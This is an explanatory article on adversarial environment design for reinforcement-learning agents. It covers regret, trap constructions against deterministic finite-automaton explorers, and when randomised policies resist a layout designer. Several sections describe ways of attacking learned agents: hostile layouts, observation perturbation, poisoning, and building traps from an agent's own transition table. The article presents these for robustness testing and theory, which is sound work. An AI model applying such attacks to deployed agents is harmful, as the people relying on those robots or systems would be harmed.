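# Adversarial environment design and the robustness of deterministic learned policies

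## Policies, layouts and what it means to attack through the environment

Adversarial environment design means arranging an agent's surroundings so that the agent does badly. The agent might be a warehouse robot, a character in a video game or a program finding its way through a simulated maze, and the arrangement might include an extra wall, a misplaced crate or an awkward starting point. An attacker could do this to break a system, while researchers do it to test a system or to produce harder training material.

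These agents learned their behaviour by trial and error, and many act deterministically after training, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same action. If such an agent fails in one arrangement, it will usually fail there again in the same way, as long as neither the agent nor the arrangement changes. A single bad arrangement is therefore more useful to an attacker than it would be against an agent whose actions vary. Determinism doesn't guarantee that a bad arrangement exists, and adding randomness doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Much confusion comes from treating "deterministic", "has no memory" and "does not explore" as one property.

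### Agents, policies and families of layouts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a basic loop in which the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, the agent uses it to update an internal state, and its policy turns that state into the next action. The policy is usually a neural network, in effect a large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, change during training and normally stay fixed afterwards.

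The state of the environment is everything that is true of it at a given moment, and the observation is the part the agent receives. In a maze, the state includes every wall, while the observation may cover only the few cells ahead. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. An agent that uses only the current image cannot tell these places apart, but an agent that remembers how it got there may be able to.

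An episode is one run from start to finish. Its return is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy works through the case of γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the goal. An agent that arrives after 15 steps gets a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is averaged in this way because the policy, the environment and the choice of environment can all be random.

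That last source of chance matters most here. Developers usually train an agent on a family of mazes rather than one fixed maze. Each maze in the family is a layout, which research papers call a level. In the example maze family in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), the layout sets the positions of the goal and the obstacles, while the rules of movement and the reward stay the same. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes such a family as an environment with some parameters left blank, such as the positions of the blocks. Filling in the blanks gives one layout, usually written θ.

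The training distribution gives the probability of each layout appearing during training. In Procgen, a benchmark of video games with program-generated levels, training draws evenly from 200 fixed levels, while testing draws from the full set of levels (*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Zero-shot generalisation is an agent's performance on layouts it has never met, with no further learning. The simplest way to improve it is domain randomisation, which means training on layouts drawn from a fixed random distribution. Dennis and colleagues point out that the resulting policy does well on average but has no guarantee for any particular hard layout, and that randomly scattered blocks seldom form anything like a maze.

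### Why agents are random in training and often fixed in use

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best never learns whether another action would earn more reward. Training therefore adds randomness. In the simplest method, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and its top-rated action otherwise. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from DeepMind, started one of their agents at ε = 1, so that every action was random, and lowered ε to 0.01 over 900,000 steps. Where actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, developers commonly add random noise to the action instead.

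Another method rewards the agent for being unpredictable. Entropy measures how random a choice is. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, a teaching page on a popular training algorithm, uses the example of a coin, which has high entropy if it is fair (1 bit) and low entropy if it nearly always lands heads (about 0.08 bits if it does so 99 times in 100). At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus of α times the entropy of its policy at that step. A larger α encourages more exploration, and the bonus can keep a policy from settling too early on mediocre behavior.

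It is less clear than textbooks suggest how much of the benefit of an entropy bonus comes from exploration. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) showed that finding a good policy is hard even when the algorithm has the exact gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, and so has no sampling error. In some environments, higher entropy smoothed the landscape the algorithm has to climb. So an agent trained with an entropy bonus has not necessarily learned to investigate its environment.

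After training, developers often remove the randomness from a policy, so that the agent takes its most probable action or, where actions are continuous, the mean of its distribution. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi et al., 2024) describes this as common practice and attributes it to the need for reliability, safety and traceability, which random controllers typically fail to provide in settings such as autonomous driving and industrial plants. A follow-up, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani et al., 2025), calls it "deterministic deployment" and gives conditions under which training with noise provably still leads to the best deterministic policy.

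Another reason to evaluate policies deterministically is that scores tend to go up. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, an advice page for the Stable-Baselines3 software library, recommends trying the deterministic setting at evaluation because it often performs better, and OpenAI's page makes the same observation about the mean action. *SegDAC* (2025), a recent paper on robot manipulation, runs stochastic policies in deterministic mode for all its reported tests.

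Choosing actions deterministically often works better than sampling them, but not always. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm of that name, recommends the mean action but notes that it is not generally the action with the highest return, because training maximizes both return and entropy. *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) got slightly better results by sampling actions at evaluation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a deterministic policy can become brittle when its estimate of the state is noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (2020), the deterministic version of one agent got its character stuck in a corner that nobody had designed as a trap, while the random version helped it escape.

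### Determinism, memory and exploration

Determinism caused the failure in the corner only in combination with a lack of memory. A policy without memory acts on its current observation alone. The table below separates the two factors.

| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | A reactive network that always takes its top-rated action | Depth-first search |
| **Random** | A random walk | A recurrent network that samples its actions |

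In a maze where only the agent moves and every move has a deterministic result, the reactive network can get stuck in a loop. If the agent returns to a cell it has already visited, it sees what it saw before, makes the same move and reaches the same next cell, so it repeats the loop until the episode runs out.

A random walk breaks such loops. In a finite maze where every move can be undone, it eventually reaches any reachable goal with probability one, though this can take a very long time. Test-time exploration, in the strict sense, means acting after training in order to learn about the current layout. A random walk does not explore in this sense, because it keeps no record of where it has been and learns nothing about the layout.

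Contrary to the usual assumption, depth-first search explores a maze thoroughly without any randomness. At each junction it takes the first untried passage in a fixed order, such as leftmost first. When it reaches a dead end or a junction it recognises, it returns to the last junction that still has an untried passage. It walks each corridor at most twice, so it covers a maze of 50 corridors in at most 100 corridor-lengths. A hostile designer can put the goal at the end of the last passage it will try, which may be enough to defeat it under a tight step limit, but no arrangement of walls can trap it forever. However, it needs memory that grows with the maze, and the theorems about trapping deterministic explorers depend on this memory requirement.

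Real systems show the same trade. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) trained a network to score situations in planning problems by how close they are to the goal, and then always moved to the best-scoring neighbour. Because the learned scores were imperfect, this greedy rule could go round in circles. The paper describes two ways out. One adds noise to the choice. The other, which its authors tested, stays deterministic but remembers the situations already visited and picks the best one not yet seen. Randomness and memory are substitutes here, at least for the purpose of escaping loops. (The repair was cheaper than depth-first search and weaker: when no unvisited neighbour remained, the run simply failed.)

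A recurrent network carries a set of numbers forward from one step to the next, so it has a memory even though its weights no longer change. If it also samples its actions, it has both memory and randomness, but it still may not explore. Training may have taught it to look around, or to head straight for where the goal usually was. Sampling also doesn't guarantee much variety, since a policy that puts 99 per cent of its probability on one action is random by definition but behaves almost like a deterministic one.

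### The attack

In a layout attack, the designer chooses a solvable layout before the episode begins and keeps it fixed throughout. The designer does not alter the agent's weights or sensors, and the sensor readings are accurate, so any failure results from how the policy acts on correct information.

A layout is solvable if some policy reaches the goal within the time allowed. If layouts don't have to be solvable, the attack is trivial. Dennis and colleagues show that a designer rewarded only for the agent's low return learns to wall off the goal, and we learn nothing about the agent from its failure there.

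Most published attacks on reinforcement learning alter the agent's observations rather than its environment, for example by shifting pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, so that the agent acts on a false picture of an unchanged world. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, note that this requires real-time access to the agent, which someone who can only move furniture does not have. In poisoning, another well-known threat, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the agent learns the wrong weights. A layout attack leaves the weights unchanged, and checking the camera feed or auditing the training data would reveal nothing wrong. Wang and Liu add that the same rearrangements can occur by accident when the deployment environment differs from the training environment, so searching for harmful layouts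 also tests robustness.

Results about such attacks are hard to compare unless one knows what the designer could change. Wang and Liu restrict the designer tightly. Their agents cook onion soup in a simulated kitchen, and the designer may put an onion or a dish on an empty counter that the agent can reach, or put onions in an empty pot. The number of changes is capped, and the altered kitchen must be one that could have arisen from the normal starting point. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the designer places the blocks and the goal, which gives it far more options, so an agent that withstands Wang and Liu's designer may well fail in these mazes.

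What the attacker knows about the policy matters just as much. Wang and Liu assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network itself and calculates how strongly each small change would push the agent off its usual actions. A weaker designer could only run the agent and watch. Leike and colleagues built an environment where a "foe" has even less to work with. It guesses the agent's next choice from its past choices, then hides the reward in one of two boxes. They tested two agents, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow, whose only randomness came from the ε setting described above, did reasonably well at first but poorly once ε had fallen to 0.01 and its behaviour had become nearly predictable. A2C learned to choose at random and did almost as well as possible.

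The protection randomness offers also depends on whether the designer chooses the layout before or after learning the agent's random bits. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on software for robot manipulation, uses the standard observation that any random policy is a deterministic function with an extra input, action = f(z, ε), where z is the information available to the policy and ε (here no longer a probability) is a string of random bits from outside. If the designer must commit to a layout before the agent draws those bits, the layout has to work against all the runs the agent might produce. If the designer sees the bits first, or knows the seed of the generator that makes them, the policy is deterministic as far as that designer is concerned, and the randomness gives no protection.

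Some designers fall in between and react during the episode. Dennis and colleagues' formal definition lets the free parameters change at every step. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, go further in practice and generate each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it. A designer that places walls in response to the agent's moves is a stronger opponent than one that fixes them at the start, so a failure against it is weaker evidence that a fixed bad layout exists.

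### Average return, worst case and regret

Suppose a family has 100 solvable layouts, all equally likely. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Agent A is deterministic and reaches the goal in 99 layouts but never in the hundredth. Agent B is partly random and reaches the goal with probability 0.9 in every layout.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.99 | 0.90 |
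| Worst-case return | 0 | 0.90 |
| Largest regret | 1 | 0.10 |

A is the better agent by average return, which is the mean over the training distribution, but useless by worst-case return, which is the expected return on the layout where the agent does worst. Worst-case return is the measure that matters when somebody else picks the layout. Training for average return also does little to correct a rare failure. If the hundredth layout had turned up once in a million episodes, A's average would have been 0.999999, and fixing the fault would have raised it by almost nothing. A designer could still choose that layout. Mead and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a maze game with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can ignore both, but in a very small share the door blocks the only way to the goal, and those layouts are potentially the hardest to learn.

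Worst-case return has a defect of its own. Add a layout in which walls seal off the goal, and the worst-case return becomes 0 for A, for B and for every other agent. Regret avoids this by asking how much better one could have done. In the notation of Mead and colleagues,

Regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where π is the agent's policy, U is its expected return on layout θ, and π\* is the best policy for that layout. On the sealed maze both terms are 0, so the regret is 0 and the last row of the table stands. The correction also matters among solvable layouts. With γ = 0.99, a perfect agent whose goal lies 200 steps away earns only about 0.13. A designer who minimises return would count that maze as a success, while its regret is zero. Wang and Liu can work with worst-case return because they keep the permitted changes small and assume that these do not directly get in the agent's way.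 Where the designer builds whole mazes, regret is the safer measure, and minimax regret, the aim of making the largest regret as small as possible, is the usual target for training against such a designer.

Regret can still penalize an agent for lacking information, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the layout, which in effect knows the layout already. In the room with two boxes, suppose the right box scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and the agent gets a single guess with no clue to the reward's location. Both placements of the reward are solvable. An agent that always opens the left box has a regret of 1 when the reward is on the right, and one that tosses a fair coin has a regret of one half in either case. No policy can bring the largest regret below one half, however long it trains, because the agent can't know where the reward is before it guesses.

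## Proofs that a deterministic explorer can be trapped

A deterministic agent can be trapped in a loop even if it has a memory. Suppose the environment is also deterministic and has S possible states (in a fixed maze where only the agent moves, one for each free cell), and the agent's memory has K possible contents. A configuration is a state paired with the contents of the memory, so there are S × K configurations. Each one determines the next: the state gives the observation, the observation and memory give the action and the new memory, and the state and action give the new state. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after S × K steps, it must have repeated a configuration, so it will repeat the same loop forever.

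Suppose the agent takes S × K steps without reaching the goal. Counting the start, its path includes S × K + 1 configurations, but only S × K distinct ones exist, so at least one has occurred twice. After the second occurrence, the agent will do the same thing it did after the first. It will therefore repeat the stretch between them forever, and because the goal is not on that stretch, the agent will never reach it.

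A tester can therefore stop the run at that point, or as soon as a configuration repeats, and record a permanent failure. But the count doesn't show that any layout produces such a failure. Depth-first search, for instance, reaches every reachable goal before repeating a configuration. The argument also lapses once anything random enters, such as a slipping wheel or a sampled action. (An obstacle that moves on a fixed timetable only makes S larger.)

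### A wall-follower beside a pillar

A left-hand wall follower is an agent that keeps the wall on its left. At each step it checks the cells to its left, ahead, to its right and behind, in that order, then turns toward the first free one and moves into it. It remembers only which way it is facing, so K = 4. A room of 10 by 10 cells that is empty except for one blocked cell, a pillar well away from the outer walls, has S = 99 free cells, so S × K = 396.

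The agent starts just west of the pillar, facing south, with the pillar on its left. It moves south to the corner cell, where its left side is free, so it turns and moves east. The pillar is again on its left, so it goes straight on to the next corner, turns north, and continues around the pillar in the same way. After eight moves it is back in its first cell, facing south. It will circle those eight cells forever and never reach a goal in any of the other 91, even though a clear path to it exists.

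The agent cannot detect its mistake from where it stands. Friemel, Liedtke and Scheffer (2025), in *Tile Reconfiguration by a Finite Automaton*, use the same hand-on-the-wall rule for a small robot walking on a shape made of tiles, and point out that the robot cannot tell locally whether it is following the outer edge of the shape or the edge of a hole. An agent with enough memory to count to twenty will escape this particular pillar if it then walks off in a straight line. But the designer can study the new agent and draw a new room to trap it. The classical theorems establish whether the designer can always succeed.

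### The theorems and their assumptions

The theorems model the agent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state and move for each combination of current state and sensor input. Claude Shannon designed a mechanical mouse that could explore any maze on a 5 by 5 grid. More than twenty years later, in 1978, Lothar Budach proved that no finite automaton can explore every maze. *Graph Exploration* (Devismes, Dieudonné and Labourel, 2024) summarises this history.

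Budach's mazes are finite connected pieces of the square grid, of any size. The automaton exploring them always knows which way is north, but it senses only which directions are open at its current cell, and it can't leave marks. For every such automaton, there is a maze with a cell that the automaton never visits.

The order matters here: the designer sees the automaton first and draws the maze second. No single finite maze defeats all automata, because a large enough automaton can simply store the route. (Short statements of the theorem sometimes have "any maze" where they mean "every maze". Plenty of mazes are easy.)

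A little outside help overturns the result. A pebble is a marker that the agent can drop, recognise and pick up again. Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm (2018), in *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents*, describe how the number of pebbles needed to explore every maze fell. Shah used five, Blum and Sakoda used four, and Blum and Kozen used two. Hoffmann then proved that one is not enough. Blum and Kozen also showed that two cooperating automata can explore every maze without pebbles.

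These remedies depend on the compass. In a general network of corridors, the doors at each junction have only numbers, and door 1 at one junction has no relation to door 1 at the next. Blum and Kozen found finite networks of this kind, drawn on a flat surface with three corridors at every junction, that three automata cannot explore. Rollik extended this result to every finite team of automata. *More efficient periodic traversal in anonymous undirected graphs* (Czyzowicz, Dobrev and colleagues, 2009) reports that Cook and Rackoff let each automaton jump to wherever another one stood, and that the team still could not explore some networks.

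### Building a trap from the agent's own table

A simple case shows how a designer can use an agent's transition table to build a trap. Czyzowicz and colleagues write the agent as a function f(s, i, d) = (s′, i′), where an agent in state s that enters a junction with d doors through door i switches to state s′ and leaves through door i′. Their simplest agent, another wall-follower, has one state and always leaves by the next door in order. At a junction with three doors, it leaves through door 2 if it entered through door 1, through door 3 if it entered through door 2, and through door 1 if it entered through door 3.

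To trap the agent, the designer draws a triangle of three junctions and numbers its corridors 1, 2 and 3, with the same number on the doors at both ends of each corridor. The agent starts at the junction between corridors 3 and 1 and leaves by door 1. It arrives through a door 1, leaves by door 2, arrives through a door 2, leaves by door 3, and is back where it began. One door at each corner is unused, so the designer builds an identical triangle, joins each corner to its twin through these doors, and puts the goal in the second triangle. The layout has only six junctions and the goal is one corridor away from the agent's route, but the agent goes round the first triangle forever.

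The same construction works for an automaton with K states. If every junction has three doors, and every corridor has the same number at both ends, then the agent's next move depends only on its state and the door it has just used. There are at most 3K such combinations, so its sequence of exits must start repeating within 3K moves. The designer can work out this sequence from the automaton's transition table before drawing the maze.

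The designer then joins the repeating part into a ring (going through it twice if necessary) and attaches any dead ends that the agent enters and backs out of, plus any corridors that it walks only at the start. A ring with branches has no more corridors than junctions. Filling three doors at every junction would take 1.5 times as many corridors as junctions, so some doors always remain free, and the designer uses them to attach a second copy that the agent never enters. If the agent's moves cancel out and it only moves back and forth, the designer needs only the branches.

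The size of this trap grows in proportion to K. Fraigniaud and colleagues found smaller ones, with at most K + 1 junctions, in which some corridor goes unwalked. The need for memory follows at once. An agent that can explore every network of n junctions must have at least n states, which takes log₂ n bits. For a million junctions that is about 20 bits. (Czyzowicz and colleagues credit the log n bound to Rollik's earlier work.)

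Teams of automata need much larger traps. Disser and colleagues build theirs out of barriers. A barrier is a piece of network with two entrances that a given number of automata cannot cross. They start with a barrier against one automaton and replace corridors with copies of it, so that a pair can only get through by staying close together. Two automata that stay close soon repeat a pattern of states and relative positions, and the designer uses that pattern to build a barrier against pairs, then against three automata, and so on. For k automata with s states each, the trap has on the order of s^(2^(5k)) junctions. For two automata with ten states each, that is 10^1024, ignoring constants. For the same case, the earlier bound from Fraigniaud and colleagues gives 10^(10^10), and Rollik's gives an exponential tower of five tens.

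Czyzowicz and colleagues note that the impossibility proofs for general networks rely on an adversary who numbers the doors misleadingly. With helpful numbering, the one-state agent that got stuck in the triangle can tour any network of n junctions in at most 4⅓n moves. When the agent has a compass, the designer has no door numbers to choose, and Budach's theorem shows that walls alone are enough to trap it. His result is therefore the closest of these to a layout attack, in which the agent's sensors are accurate.

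### What escapes the traps

A random walk eventually escapes every finite trap with two-way corridors, but it can take a long time. Aleliunas and colleagues showed that in a connected network with n junctions and m corridors, the expected time to visit every junction, called the cover time, is at most 2m(n − 1) steps. The room with the pillar has 99 free cells and 176 links between neighbouring cells, so the bound is 34,496 steps. That is slow for such a small room, though the true cover time is probably lower, and the wall-follower never reaches its goal there.

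Disser and colleagues note that random walks may need exponential time when an environment has one-way passages. Suppose an agent faces 20 ledges in a row, where a right choice takes it up one ledge and a wrong choice drops it back to the start. If it tosses a fair coin at each ledge, it needs 20 right choices in succession, which takes 2,097,150 tosses on average, although the layout can be solved in 20 moves. A designer who can build drops or doors that lock behind the agent can therefore make a random walk impractically slow.

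Software also rarely has true randomness. A random walk driven by a generator with a 64-bit internal state is a finite automaton with 2^64 states, or a small multiple of that. Budach's theorem therefore applies, and a trap exists, although anyone is unlikely to encounter it by accident.

Randomness can also prove that a deterministic solution exists. A universal traversal sequence is a fixed list of door numbers that takes an agent through every junction of every network of a given size, wherever it starts, provided that all junctions have the same number of doors. The existence proof runs as follows for three doors:

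1. A random walk twice as long as the bound on the cover time misses some junction with probability at most one half. The chance that each of t such walks in a row misses something is at most 2^(−t).
2. There are finitely many ways to wire up n junctions and choose a start, roughly n^(3n) at most. With t a suitable multiple of n log n, the chance of failure on any one of them falls below one divided by their number.
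3. Adding up these chances over all layouts and starts gives a total below one. So at least one list of moves fails on none of them.

The list has polynomial length, and an agent following it is deterministic. However, the proof doesn't identify the list, and storing a long list takes a lot of memory. Nisan's method computes a suitable list with memory of order (log n)², but that list is much longer, around n^(log n).

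Omer Reingold closed the gap with a slightly different kind of list, the universal exploration sequence, which Koucký had introduced. Each entry is the number of doors the agent counts on from the one it has just come through. A list of only ones is the wall-follower's rule. Koucký observed that 2n ones are enough to explore any tree, meaning any maze without loops. A free-standing pillar creates a loop, which is why it causes the wall-follower so much trouble.

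Reingold showed how to compute, using memory of order log n, a list that works for every network of n junctions. In outline, his method mathematically transforms the network into one so well connected that short routes link all its junctions, then tries all those routes. Each route takes only order log n bits to write down. Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that memory of order log n is necessary, so the memory requirement is settled up to a constant factor.

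| Explorer | Random | Memory | Result in networks with two-way corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | No | Fixed | Some network defeats it |
| Random walk | Yes | None | Visits every junction with probability one |
| Reingold's method | No | Order log n bits | Visits every junction |
| Depth-first search | No | A record of the places visited | Walks each corridor at most twice, if places are recognisable |

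Memory can therefore replace randomness, and the amount required grows very slowly with the size of the layout. Pebbles can in turn replace the memory. Disser and colleagues run Reingold's method with too little memory to finish, but enough to take the agent through a fair number of junctions. The agent then stores information by placing pebbles along that route, and the extra storage lets it go further and store more. An agent with constant memory needs on the order of log log n pebbles in all.

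Determinism alone does not prevent an agent from solving mazes, even if the agent senses nothing. *Solvability of Mazes by Blind Robots* (David and Tiba, 2018) describes a single endless list of compass moves that solves every finite maze. Finite mazes can be numbered, so the list begins with a route that solves maze 1, continues with a route that solves maze 2 from wherever the first route would have left the agent in that maze, and so on. This does not contradict Budach's theorem, because the agent must keep its place in an endless list, which it cannot do with a fixed amount of memory.

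### What L = BPL adds

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of L = BPL, a much more general statement about memory and randomness. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with working memory of order log n, where n is the length of the input. BPL is the class that programs can solve with the same amount of memory if they may toss coins and err with probability up to one third. Aaronson (2026) calls L = BPL one of the great conjectures about removing randomness from computation in *The Mathocalypse*, and adds that nobody seriously doubted it.

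Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, listed the result among the main ones in theoretical computer science the day after its release. An update to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) records that OpenAI supplied a version for the proof checker Lean soon afterwards. The Lean theorem also covers RL, the class with one-sided error, and applies to programs that halt in polynomial time for every outcome of their coin flips. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the previous record was a deterministic simulation by Hoza that used memory of order (log n)^(3/2) / √(log log n).

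For mazes, the theorem covers only programs that can read the map and answer a yes-or-no question about it. If a randomized program can answer such a question with memory of order log n, a deterministic program can answer the same question with at most a constant factor more memory. Hoza explains the equality this way in *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation*. Reingold's theorem had already established this for the question of whether the goal is reachable through two-way corridors.

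The theorem does not give an agent inside a maze a new way to explore it. A program in L can look up any part of its input as often as it likes, while the agent sees only its surroundings and must walk to see more. The proof relies heavily on that access, starting from the full table of the program's possible configurations, a matrix S of the probabilities of passing from one to another, and the exact formula p₀ = (I − S)⁻¹e. This equals e + Se + S²e + …, which is a finite sum because the program always halts. An agent that has just entered an unknown maze has no such table, and the theorem doesn't by itself provide a fixed list of moves that would work without one.

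L = BPL also does not remove the traps for automata with fixed memory. A program that simulates a random walk needs about log₂ n bits to record the walker's position. A walker actually in the maze doesn't have to store its position, so it can walk randomly with no memory at all. Both cases count as "order log n" in L = BPL, but Budach's theorem depends on the difference between no memory and log n bits. The equality also leaves open whether a deterministic program can solve every maze with one-way passages using order log n bits, since a random walk doesn't solve those mazes efficiently.

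### How far the theorems reach neural policies

A trained network with fixed weights, finite precision and deterministic actions is a finite automaton, so in principle the theorems apply to it. But a recurrent network that carries forward 256 values of 16 bits each has 4,096 bits of memory, so K, the number of possible memory contents, can be as large as 2^4096, or about 10^1233. The theorem then guarantees a trap with at most K + 1 junctions, but a trap of that size would be impossible to build. The counting argument is also impractical as a test, because S × K steps would outlast any experiment.

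Exploring a 20 by 20 maze takes a small multiple of 9 bits by Reingold's method, so this network has ample memory for the job, but training may not have taught it to use that memory. The theorems limit what the best automaton with K states can do, and a trained network may be far from the best. If an agent sees the same wall step after step, the numbers it carries forward may stop changing, after which it behaves like a purely reactive policy. A layout of a few dozen cells could then trap it. A tester who logs the network's memory along with the state of the maze can prove such a failure by finding exactly the same combination of the two twice.

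The assumption of local sensing also fails for many trained agents. Some receive the whole map at every step, including their own position. With that information, a deterministic policy without memory can in principle be optimal on every layout, because at each step it can compute the shortest route and take the first move. If it fails, it has miscalculated the route, and no theorem about exploration made that error inevitable. Coordinates or distinctive landmarks help less than a full map but still let an agent recognise a place it has visited. Devismes and colleagues assume recognisable places and unlimited memory, and under these assumptions a deterministic agent can explore every network. An agent that can push a crate or leave a door open may even be able to make its own landmarks, which would serve as something like pebbles.

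In another respect, the danger is greater than the theorems imply. A trap in Budach's sense holds the agent forever, but when steps are limited, a layout only has to make the agent waste enough of them, as with depth-first search. Reingold's method is an extreme case, because it visits every junction in polynomial time but could run out of steps in almost any ordinary benchmark.

The layouts in such benchmarks also have a maximum size, and with that limit a trap is no longer guaranteed to exist for every deterministic policy. David and Tiba consider an 8 by 8 board that can have a wall between any two adjacent squares. There are 2^112 ways to place the walls, and a single finite list of moves, followed blindly, visits every accessible square in all of them. Their construction deals with the mazes one after another, which makes the list extremely long, but following it is a deterministic policy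 that no layout in the family can trap, given enough time. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular trained policy has a trap in its family.

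## When random choice protects against a layout designer

Memory can keep an agent from walking in circles, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose before learning anything about the layout. Suppose a corridor ends in n identical closed doors, with the goal behind one of them, and the episode ends after the agent opens one door. If the agent always opens door 3, a designer who knows this puts the goal behind another door, and the agent always fails. An agent that picks a door uniformly at random succeeds with probability 1/n wherever the goal is.

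No policy can guarantee more. An agent's probabilities of opening the n doors add up to 1, so at least one door has a probability of 1/n or less, and the designer can use that one. An agent that opens three doors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a worst case of 0.2, when even odds would have given it one third. (The room with two boxes is the case n = 2.)

Random choice gives a modest guarantee: it only removes the certainty of failure. An agent choosing at random among 100 doors, one of them correct, still fails 99 times in 100. If it must pass through three corridors in a row with ten doors each, its chance of success is one in a thousand. Randomness therefore helps most when the agent can try again.

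If the agent may keep opening doors until it finds the goal, a deterministic searcher with memory works through them in a fixed order. The designer uses the last door in that order, and the search takes n tries. A searcher that shuffles the order beforehand is equally likely to succeed on any try from the first to the nth, so it needs (n + 1)/2 on average. For ten doors, the worst cases are:

| Agent | Chance of success with one try | Tries needed with retries |
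|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice, no memory | 0 | Never succeeds |
| Fixed order, memory | 0 | 10 |
| Fresh random choice each time, no memory | 0.1 | 10 on average, with no upper limit |
| Shuffled order, memory | 0.1 | 5.5 on average |
| Shuffled order, memory, but the designer sees the shuffle first | 0 | 10 |

If the episode allows k < n tries, the fixed order is still certain to fail, while the shuffled order succeeds with probability k/n.

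In every row but the last, the designer knows the policy but not its random draws. Keeping the policy secret can protect a deterministic agent for a while, since always choosing door 3 is as good as choosing at random against a designer who has no idea which door the agent prefers. But observing one run reveals that preference, whereas observing a thousand runs of the evenly random agent doesn't help the designer predict its next choice.

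### The minimax theorem and Yao's principle

The doors are an instance of what game theory calls a matrix game. Write down a table with a row for each deterministic policy, a column for each layout and the agent's return in each cell. For a single try at n doors, the table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. A randomised policy is a set of probabilities p over the rows, and a randomised designer is a set of probabilities q over the columns. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that, for any finite table,

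max over p of min over θ of U(p, θ) = min over q of max over π of U(π, q),

where U is the expected return, θ a single layout and π a single deterministic policy. The left side is the most the agent can guarantee by randomising, and the right side is the least to which a randomising designer can hold it. With n doors both are 1/n.

A linear program gives the agent's best p, as Littman (1994) explains in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The program finds the largest v for which some p earns at least v in every column. In rock, paper, scissors, it returns a probability of one third for each move and a v of 0, while any fixed move loses every time to an opponent who expects it.

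If the agent may not randomise, it can guarantee at most the highest of the row minimums, which is 0 for the doors. The benefit of randomness is the difference between v and this figure. It is zero whenever one deterministic policy does as well as possible on every layout. An agent with a full map has such a policy, and depth-first search is one if time doesn't matter. Randomness therefore helps only when different layouts require different actions and the agent cannot tell the layouts apart before it has to act.

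Yao's principle uses the theorem to prove limits on what randomised policies can guarantee. For any probability distribution over layouts, no randomised policy can guarantee a better result than the best deterministic policy achieves on average. A randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, so its average is no better than the best of theirs, and its worst case is no better than its average. In the doors example with retries, if the goal is equally likely to be behind each of the n doors, every fixed order without repeats takes (n + 1)/2 tries on average, so no randomised policy can guarantee a lower expected number of tries.

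The same reasoning explains why ordinary training gives an agent no reason to keep acting randomly. When layouts are drawn from a fixed distribution, as in domain randomisation, some deterministic policy with memory does at least as well on average as any randomised policy. Randomness helps only when a designer can choose the layout in response to the policy.

### What the designer sees before acting

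Computer scientists worked out how much the timing matters while studying online algorithms, which must answer requests one at a time without knowing what comes next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes three kinds of adversary. All three know the algorithm, and each is scored relative to its own cost of serving the same requests.

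- An oblivious adversary writes out the whole sequence of requests in advance.
- An adaptive online adversary chooses each request after seeing the program's earlier answers, but has to serve the request itself straight away.
- An adaptive offline adversary also chooses as it goes, but works out its own answers at the end, with perfect hindsight.

The main example is a computer's cache, a fast memory with room for K pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't there, the computer has to load it and discard another. An adversary can defeat any deterministic rule by always requesting the page the rule has just discarded. In the worst case, even the best such rule makes K times as many loads as a rule with perfect foresight. Against an oblivious adversary, a randomised rule can reduce that ratio to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For a cache of 100 pages, that is about 5.2 instead of 100.

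Randomisation gives no advantage against the adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if a randomised algorithm achieves some ratio against every such adversary, a deterministic algorithm achieves it too. They treat the exchange as a game in which a position is winning for the adversary if it can make a request that keeps its position winning whatever the algorithm answers. If the opening position is not winning for the adversary, every request has at least one answer that keeps the adversary from winning, and an algorithm that always gives such an answer needs no randomness. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find those answers. Ben-David and colleagues credit Deng and Mahajan with a game in which a computable randomised strategy performs perfectly but no computable deterministic strategy achieves any ratio.

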